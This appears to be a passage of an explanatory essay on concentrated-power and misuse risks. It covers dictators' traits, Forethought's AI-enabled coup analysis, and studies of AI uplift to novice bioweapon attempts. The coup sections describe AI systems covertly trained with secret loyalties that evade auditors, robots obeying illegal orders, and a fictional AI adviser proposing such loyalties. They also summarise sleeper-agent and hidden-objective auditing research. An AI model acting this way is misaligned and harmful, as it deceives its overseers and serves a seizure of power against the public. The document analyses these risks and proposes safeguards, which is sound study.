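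Fanatics may die for their cause, and many kill out of sincere conviction, whereas manipulators generally look after themselves. But Althaus and his co-authors think that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have highly elevated dark traits. If nearly every murderous ideology had a cruel and grandiose leader, it is very hard to tell from the historical record whether the ideology, the leader or the combination caused the harm.

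Althaus and Baumann conceded in 2020 that fanatical ideologies plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities did. One of their replies was that tens of millions of people already work against such ideologies or for political stability. That is a reason to study personality, but it doesn't show that personality caused the harm. Their more relevant replies were that people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence, so a leader's character may partly explain the choice of ideology, and that ideologies leave leaders room to choose. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm.

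The Soviet comparison is useful because the country and the official doctrine stayed the same, but circumstances changed. Khrushchev's colleagues had lived through Stalin's purges and had strong reason to prevent another.

Political instability is another rival explanation. Hong and Kim (2019) write in *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?* that researchers usually explain mass killing as a government's response to threats, especially war and revolution. However, in about 40 per cent of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, the victims lived in areas the killers already securely controlled. Scholars had often attributed such cases to leaders' ideological preferences, but van der Maat, in *Genocidal Consolidation*, attributes them to rivalry within the ruling elite.

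Althaus and Baumann reply that chaos also favours leaders with dark traits, since anyone reluctant to murder and betray is at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but it also supports the critics. If instability produces both cruel leaders and mass killing, the two will occur together even if the leaders' cruelty doesn't add to the killing. Character could still explain why few of the many rulers who face dangerous rivals respond with massacres.

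Hindsight may also bias these accounts, since writers who know how many people died may see dark traits in the rulers responsible. Contemporaries often judged these rulers differently. Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, and Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Althaus and Baumann take such misjudgements as evidence that people are bad at recognising dark traits, though they allow that some of the statements were diplomatic. A sceptic could conclude instead that later writers read the traits into the record. Hindsight can also make rulers seem more benevolent than they were, and Althaus and Baumann's examples of more benevolent autocrats, such as Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, are men whose policies they consider relatively beneficial.

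Specific acts are better evidence of a leader's character than general impressions. We can learn something about a man from his order to make a family watch a torture session, however many people died under his rule. But the acts that Althaus and Baumann describe mostly date from the dictators' years in power, when power may already have changed them, and they cite only one biography for the claim that Mao enjoyed torture. A fair test would also need to include equally cruel rulers who did little damage, whose personalities historians have had less reason to study.

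### Well-meaning rulers without checks

Sincere people can also do great harm when nobody can overrule them, for example by prolonging a war out of conviction. Ayatollah Khomeini described Iran's war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, and Jones and Olken mention the view that this prevented peace negotiations for years.

In the comments on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a doctoral student in sociology argues that confident worldviews can also be dangerous when they seem rational and benevolent to their holders. The student cites Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, where anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and a million people with Western encouragement. A co-author of the essay replies that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, and that American officials hid such operations from Congress and the public because they violated democratic principles. Another commenter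 objects that communists excuse their own record the same way, by blaming leaders who betrayed the doctrine. On either account, many of those who encouraged the killings believed they were defending freedom, and they escaped the checks that might have stopped them.

*From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin, 2008) reports that limits on executive power are particularly effective at reducing mass killing. Mass political participation without such limits makes governments more likely to target civilians, so elections alone are not enough to protect them.

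Checks can matter more than character even when character matters a great deal. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the harm each kind of ruler does.

| Ruler | With effective checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 1 | 20 |
| Power-seeking and manipulative | 2 | 60 |

Suppose one ruler in ten is manipulative. Without checks, the average harm is 24 units. Screening out every manipulative ruler would reduce it only to 20, because well-meaning rulers would still do harm, while effective checks would reduce it to 1.1. Checks reduce harm more than perfect screening does whenever an unchecked well-meaning ruler does more harm than the average checked ruler.

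But rulers can dismantle checks. Althaus and his co-authors argue that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their violent convictions years before they took power, and then built regimes that reflected them. Suppose that manipulative rulers who inherit effective checks destroy them half the time, and that well-meaning rulers never do. A manipulative ruler then does 31 units of harm on average, and the average across all rulers rises from 1.1 to 4. Screening out every manipulative ruler would lower it to 1, removing three-quarters of the harm. Screening would help less if sincere reformers who trust nobody else with power also destroyed checks.

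The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise. Where checks are weak and the state can carry out orders, the person in charge makes a large difference, and dark traits are plausibly part of the reason. Nobody has measured how much harm those traits add after accounting for ideology and circumstances, so *d* could be large or modest. The second premise also depends on the fourth, because a controller's character matters much less if the checks hold. *d* counts only the extra harm that manipulative people do, so the formula leaves out the harm that well-meaning people do with the same unchecked power.

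## How advanced AI could let a few people take and keep power

A court can rule against a head of government, but the ruling takes effect only if soldiers, police and officials act on it. Rulers are restrained by their dependence on such people, and Dean Ball thinks AI could remove that restraint.

### How coups succeed without AI

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power suddenly. In an executive coup, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

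Military coups depend on what soldiers expect of each other. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that they have won, or they gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone present supports the coup, which becomes true if nobody objects.

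A very small force can therefore be enough. Hadshar mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In established democracies, soldiers' expectations of each other work against plotters. They each assume the others will uphold the constitution, so nobody wants to act first.

Plotters who seize power still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

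An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. A plotter doesn't have to persuade obedient robots that he will win, and automated offices and factories could keep running during a strike. Davidson thinks control of about a tenth of a country's military machines could be enough to seize power, if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

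But automation could also strengthen the check. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a conscript who fears his commander. Whether it does depends on whose orders the machines follow and who decides that.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and private access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. Their analysis assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and they stress that the systems of 2025 were nowhere near that level.

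The first risk factor is a workforce loyal to one leader. Suppose a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is doing the same. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. This risk can arise even if nobody is planning a coup when the military buys the robots.

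Existing practice makes it easier to mistakenly build military AI that obeys illegal orders. Today's systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If developers keep this design but remove the operators, nobody is left to judge whether an order is legal. Davidson says on the AXRP podcast that American law might even allow robots that simply obey the president, because the Constitution has no provision for a robot army, though he thinks such an army would clearly violate the Constitution's intent.

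The second risk factor is secret loyalty, which means that an AI system has been deliberately and covertly built to serve one person or group. The system would appear to follow the law and its official instructions until that person or group called on it. Forethought worries most about leaders of AI companies. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its own successors. Since a whole AI workforce may derive from a few models, one act of tampering could affect every customer, including the armed forces.

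The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Competing groups with equally good AI could keep each other in check, but a group with far better AI could out-plan its opponents or hack their weapons. Forethought expects fewer organisations to have access to the best systems, and fewer people within each organisation. The cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so fewer organisations can afford it, and governments may merge rival projects for security. Inside each project, executives could limit the best systems to themselves on the grounds that they are dangerous.

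A lead of a few months could also grow into a large gap in capability. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case, a competitor four months behind would face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened, and much of the fear of exclusive access depends on it.

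### How large the AI workforce could be

Let *C* be the number of calculations per second that a project's computers can perform, and *b* the number that one AI system needs to work at human speed. The project can then run *C* / *b* copies. Each copy works all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so the number of human workers the copies equal is

*W* = (*C* / *b*) × (8,760 / 1,800) ≈ 4.9 × *C* / *b*

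Forethought illustrates this with 1 to 10 billion copies of AI systems by 2030, equal to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI systems will then need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. But nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Forethought uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second, which leads to a wider range, given in a footnote, of 5 million to 50 billion workers. Both ends of that range fit a project whose computers perform about 10²³ calculations per second.

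The low figure is a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide, and the high one is about six times the world's population. Even 5 million expert workers would be an extraordinary resource for one person to control. But they would still have to wait for experiments, factories and raw materials, so their number is a poor guide to how quickly a project could build an army.

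### One scenario from start to finish

Forethought uses a fictional story to show how the three risk factors could combine. Its main character, Nathan Reeves, heads an American government AI project called Prometheus. The table lists the steps of the story and, for each one, what Forethought proposes that could stop it.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives Reeves very broad authority | Keeping several projects, or having legislators and courts oversee a single one |
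| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him | Requiring separate human teams to control each stage, and protecting staff who report abuses |
| His private AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him | Training AI systems to refuse such help, and giving other people access to the same adviser |
| His AI workforce builds in the loyalty, and each generation passes it to the next | Logging and reviewing what the systems do, and letting outsiders audit them |
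| The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that contain it | Buying from several independent developers |
| The president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state | Off-switches that work independently of the AI, and forces under different commanders |

The six safeguards are not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of stopping the plot, Reeves would succeed only once in 64 attempts. With no rival project, outsiders lack the expertise to audit his systems, and the military has no second developer to buy from. He has also dismissed his researchers, the people most likely to report him. Most of the later safeguards therefore depend on the first two, so those are the most valuable to keep.

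Reeves resembles the sincere reformer whom a test for dark traits would probably miss. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and he promises a more rational government.

### Why a president has the easier route

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson argues that a head of state wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious: he has to make sure that the robots obey him. He wouldn't need secret loyalties either, because a president could pursue this openly, claiming at each step that the commander-in-chief is entitled to do so. Rather than order a massacre, he would probably ignore one court ruling and then another, have drones clear protesters from the streets, and dismiss or jail officials who refused to go along, until everyone could see that nothing would stop him.

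The head of an AI company has exclusive access to its models by default but must keep a model's loyalty to them secret. Employees might notice odd training data, or someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. The company's general-purpose model also wouldn't control weapons directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and make them all secretly controllable, while contractors and military security staff looked for this kind of sabotage. Davidson thinks this may turn out to be impossible. In the estimates by nonplus, most of the risk likewise came from heads of government.

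AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggests another deterrent. A company that can build an AI system with a hidden loyalty has reason to worry that the system also has hidden aims of its own, and that a coup might therefore end in AI takeover. Davidson is mostly unconvinced, because the company could check for such aims using tests it had never trained the system to pass. He accepts that a worried company would be slower to push its systems into the military. This offers some protection, but only if the people in charge take the risk of takeover seriously.

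### Whether secret loyalties can be built and found

To study hidden dispositions, researchers have already built simple versions of them into language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

Later work has focused on detecting hidden goals. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not find it. *AuditBench* (2026) tested automated investigators on 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Success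 depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model, and behaviours were harder to find in models trained more thoroughly to conceal them.

So developers can build hidden dispositions into AI systems, and auditors with enough access can often find them. But these experiments were much simpler than Reeves's plot. None of the hidden behaviours had to survive several generations of AI systems or direct a complicated seizure of power, and the auditors didn't face a much more advanced opponent or an executive working against them.

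Hadshar says the hidden objectives researchers have produced so far are very basic and easy to detect, and that making a model secretly loyal might require training data so peculiar that an inspector would spot it. She mainly worries that a company won't let inspectors look, or that its lead will be so large that nobody outside has good enough AI to check its systems. The failure of Marks's fourth team supports the worry about access. A junior employee who tampered with a model would have to deceive auditors with full access to it, while a chief executive could refuse to let them in.

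### Routes that need no coup

A small group could also become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrained it. About half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI systems did most of that work, much of the money would go to their owners. Governments that got most of their revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content, even if elections continued.

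In a more extreme version, Hadshar considers whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it produced 60 per cent of global output and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 5 per cent, it would produce about 99 per cent after 20 years. However, it would have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some of the gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading for the whole period. Hadshar calls these economic routes "quite speculative", and the last condition looks especially hard to meet, since one leak or one successful imitator would break the monopoly.

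The other slow route is for the public to become less able to see what is happening. Companies and governments may develop AI in secret. Change may happen so fast that only people with the best AI can follow it. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. Lobbyists could also use AI to tailor their approach to each legislator.

Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the computer systems for a government council on AI. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models that run on Apex systems predict that blocking it will cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear that it is in the national interest, and most of those advisers come from the two merging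 companies. The proposal quietly fails without Apex having to threaten anybody.

Hadshar says researchers have studied this interference with public understanding less than the other routes, and she is unsure how well AI persuasion will work. The Apex story also assumes that the merging companies already supply nearly everyone's information. If people also had independent sources, some citizens and officials would hear the opposite advice and could compare the two.

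These routes reinforce each other. Wealth buys political influence, a misinformed public is slower to object, and a group that has seized a government can direct money and information to itself.

### What surveillance and radio have done

Existing technology offers some evidence on whether new tools help rulers suppress opposition and shape opinion. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined records of local unrest in China and of government contracts with AI companies. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition for their police after unrest.

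Governments buy cameras where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and fewer cameras would not show whether the purchases worked. The researchers therefore used the weather, which governments don't control. People are more likely to protest when it is good, but unrest rose less in good weather in places that had bought more of the technology. The contracts also helped the companies, which went on to develop more software for both the state and commercial customers.

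This is good evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government prevent protest, but much weaker evidence that such a government could do without people. Facial recognition made the existing police more effective without giving any one person a force that could act alone. Human officials decided whom to watch, and human police officers still had to find and detain the protesters the cameras identified.

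*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared German districts with better and worse radio reception to measure how radio affected political opinion. While the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places where people could hear the broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and within weeks radio was increasing the Nazi vote. Under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews.

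Nazi radio propaganda was most effective where antisemitism had long been common, and it backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. It seems to have been better at stirring up existing hatred than at converting people who didn't share it.

Unlike radio, AI systems could answer each listener individually, so they might persuade people whom a single broadcast would repel. Davidson recalls on AXRP an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written comments were about as persuasive as those of the best human commenters. The researchers appear to have abandoned plans to publish it after an outcry over their use of AI to impersonate people. Winning an online argument is also easier than keeping a population loyal for years. The German case also shows how quickly taking control of an existing medium can change its effect, which is a reason to ask who will control the AI advisers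 that people come to trust.

### Why such rule could last

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that has become very hard to reverse. Dictatorships have generally ended in one of a few ways, and advanced AI could make each of them less likely:

- Revolt: strikes and uprisings lose their force if machines do the work and the fighting.
- Betrayal: a ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems, leaving nobody in a position to overthrow him.
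- Death: AI systems could continue to pursue a dead ruler's goals.
- Foreign defeat: a country with a large enough lead in AI might have no serious rivals left.

Hadshar adds that even if rivals survive, AI might let states make commitments they cannot break. A regime could then threaten other countries into accepting it permanently.

The weakest part of this case is the claim that AI could keep a regime in power long after its founder dies. A government that ran on AI for centuries would have to keep its systems' goals unchanged through repairs, upgrades and new circumstances, and nobody has shown that this is possible. Heirs might also fight over who controls the systems. But a regime that lasted only as long as its founder could still do terrible harm, and it could be much harder to end than today's dictatorships.

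A secure ruler might also be less brutal. Hadshar notes that autocrats repress people partly to protect their position, so a ruler who could not lose power would have less reason to jail critics, and AI might make everyone rich. She doesn't find this very persuasive, and the worst rulers are a reason to agree with her, because security would remove one motive for cruelty but not spite or fanatical conviction. It would also remove the fear of punishment.

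### Whether power will stay distributed

The main reply to this argument is that power will stay distributed. Several companies compete closely, militaries adopt new technology slowly, and the scenario requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described it.

Competition is an obstacle to a coup by a company. Forethought acknowledges that the number of groups training expensive models has grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups can often match a leading model within a year or two. Rival companies could audit each other's systems, and a military that bought from several of them would not depend on any single one. Forethought thinks these trends are weaker than the ones that concentrate power, but that judgement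 relies heavily on AI research speeding up once AI automates it. If progress stays gradual, groups that are behind will probably keep catching up.

Competition does much less to restrain a head of state, who can buy from every company and demand the same obedience from each product. It may even help him, because companies competing for a large military contract have a reason to accept his terms, and competition between countries pushes militaries to deploy weapons before testing them properly.

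Slow military adoption of AI is a better protection against a head of state. Three of the four military routes to a coup that Forethought describes (a flawed chain of command, secret loyalties and hacking) require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. The fourth, a secret build-up of new weapons, requires far more advanced AI. Hadshar cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 30 per cent chance that any country in the G20 group of large economies will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Fielding one such weapon also falls far short of replacing an army. But since small forces have carried out coups before, a ruler might need to automate only a few units near the capital.

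The claim that the necessary AI is far beyond existing systems is much weaker than it was in 2025. Less than a year after the Forethought report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's estimate for Anthropic's leading model of early 2025 was about one hour. METR warns that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours. The tests also mostly involve software, which is very different from commanding troops or running a ministry.

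An opinion post on the forum LessWrong, *the coup that arrived early*, goes too far in arguing that the announcement of Mythos Preview turned the report's warning into a description of the present. For a time, Anthropic did hold hacking abilities that the public lacked, which resembles exclusive access. But it shared the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair weak software, much as Forethought had recommended for such abilities. The episode involved no hidden loyalty, automated army or attempt to take power.

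The other two parts of the reply are still true in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI keep overtaking each other, no company has a large lead, and no state has an army or a civil service that could run without people. The danger from a company head therefore still depends on a breakthrough that leaves competitors behind. For a head of state, the danger depends on whether governments require autonomous weapons to refuse a leader's illegal orders, which they have not yet decided.

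## Small groups and lone attackers with dangerous technology

Unlike a tyrant, who needs an organisation of soldiers or robots, an outside attacker needs only a technology that is destructive enough and easy enough to use. Such attackers may have no interest in power. Some might act from ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, others to extort money or to see what would happen. This part of the argument therefore depends less on dark traits than on the number of people involved, because even a very rare motive will occur somewhere among millions.

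### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

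Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to require material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why. It could have confiscated glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere, and sooner or later people would have begun destroying cities.

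Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in unprecedented ways. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Three features of the present world create the danger: police cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, no global authority can make states cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

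The more a single attack can destroy, the harder a weapon can be to build and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after one release.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people think small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, but says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries about basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of data is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily, but a weaker reason to dismiss a black ball, since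 a sudden discovery would not show up in earlier trends.

### How many attacks to expect

A simple model separates the things that matter. Let *N* be the number of people with access to a dangerous technology, *s* the share of them who try to cause mass harm with it in a given year, and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

*A* = *N* × *s* × *q*

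If attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*A* × *t*)

Suppose that each year one in a million people with access to a dangerous technology attempts an attack, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If 1,000,000 people have access, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one in ten years is about 63 per cent. If only 10,000 people have access, that chance is about 1 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the table shows how the results change when two of them vary.

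| People with access | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 0.0014 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 0.14 | 75% |

AI could raise *N* by giving people knowledge that used to take years of training, and it could raise *q* by helping them notice and correct mistakes. It probably has less effect on *s*. In the table, wider access matters far more than a somewhat better chance of success. However, people who gain access only because AI taught them will usually be less skilled than those who already had it, so the average *q* may fall as *N* grows.

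Very few people want to kill on a large scale, as critics who call the danger overstated point out, but this is already an assumption of the model. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and nobody has measured the real share. Surveys are little help, because few of the people who admit to wanting others to suffer would act on it. If the true share were one in 100 million, the ten-year chance of an attack if a million people had the means would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

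Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation would lower the risk of devastation by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose 1,000 people are willing. Halving that number would leave more than enough attackers if the technology requires only one, and would be unnecessary if it requires 100,000. It would make a difference only if the number required is more than 500 but no more than 1,000.

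The model also assumes that one attack doesn't inspire another. Bostrom expects that it would, because everyone would then know such an attack was possible.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which was well resourced and sought power, is the best historical test of what a determined group can do. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the sect turned to violence after it failed to gain influence in elections, and it set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. That year its members released what they thought was a deadly toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament, but it was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

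The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that Aum's biological programme was the most extensive discovered outside a state, and that repeated failure did not dissuade the group. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, studied the sect and interviewed key members, some of them on death row. Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that the study's lesson about biology was that people need "a hands-on feel" for laboratory work.

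Aum therefore had access and will, but a low chance of success, because it could buy laboratories but not the practical skill to use them well. This single case does not show how often such attempts fail, and NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, stresses how few cases there are to learn from. A more competent group might have killed thousands. Aum's persistence is also worrying, because a group that keeps trying for years has time to benefit from anything that raises its skill. The important question about AI is whether it can supply the practical skill that Aum lacked.

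### What novices can do with AI

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

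Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome. Chance easily explains the difference.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. Its members succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

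The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices but only weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. But they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum kept trying for years.

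AI models were already very good at answering questions about such work. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own areas. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that it was still unclear whether a novice could turn such knowledge into results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique is done rather than just describe it.

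Part of the difficulty was that the models often gave wrong advice, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found by analysing the participants' conversations. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. This part of the barrier will shrink as models improve, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what later models can do.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. Hong's results partly support this, because more than half of the novices learned to grow cells within weeks. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

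AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed this and other research and concluded that AI does make people more capable, but mainly at digital tasks.

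Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, puts the uplift from Claude Opus 4 at 2.53-fold. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then added protections to the model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. An attacker with a good plan would still have to obtain materials and do the work.

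In a newer trial that addressed a narrower question, the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, another developer's model. This design can show whether releasing Beam would add to the help that people can get elsewhere, which is what a company needs to know before a release, but not how much either model adds beyond what a search engine provides. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

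### Attackers who already have skills

It may be more useful to study people with more skill or access than novices. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. An organised group can combine its members' skills, as Aum tried to do. Insiders at laboratories can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States gain proportionally less because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter more for a state than for other attackers.

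The suspicious requests that Anthropic has reported fit this pattern. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 the company stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Enikos, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the requests appear to have come from state laboratories. If so, the users came from institutions that rulers direct, and the line between outside attackers and rulers is less clear than the argument implies.

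Forecasters also seem to think that novices are only part of the danger. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a future repeat of Hong's trial, they linked a fivefold uplift to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the simple model, a fivefold rise in novices' success would double the total risk if novices had accounted for a quarter of it beforehand.

Hacking doesn't require laboratory work, the obstacle that held Aum back. An attacker can test a method within seconds and easily try again. If AI mainly helps with digital tasks, it should help hackers more than people trying to make dangerous germs. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview are consistent with this. But most cyberattacks do far less damage than a pandemic would, and defenders can often fix the weakness an attacker used.

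### Andreessen's answer and what followed

In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called public fears about AI hysterical and rejected four of the five risks he considered. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes him on the fifth, "the one I actually agree with", which is that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

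Andreessen did not think this justified holding AI back. Two of his reasons, as summarised by Daily Maverick, were that AI is a tool, and good and bad people have always used tools, and that AI is already out in the world, in open code, published research and instructional videos. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

His comparison with older tools leaves out scale. A person with a rock can hurt a few others, while a person with a contagious germ might hurt millions. Laws that punish attackers also do little to stop someone who is willing to die.

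Although some AI models are already public, developers can still decide who may use each stronger model they train. The models that people could download in 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026, and their release did not give anyone access to the later ones. But developers' decisions to restrict access cover only part of the field. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biological AI tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. How long restrictions on general models can last depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

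Andreessen's hope for defence has more support. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and a start-up has built a model that it says can identify engineered germs.

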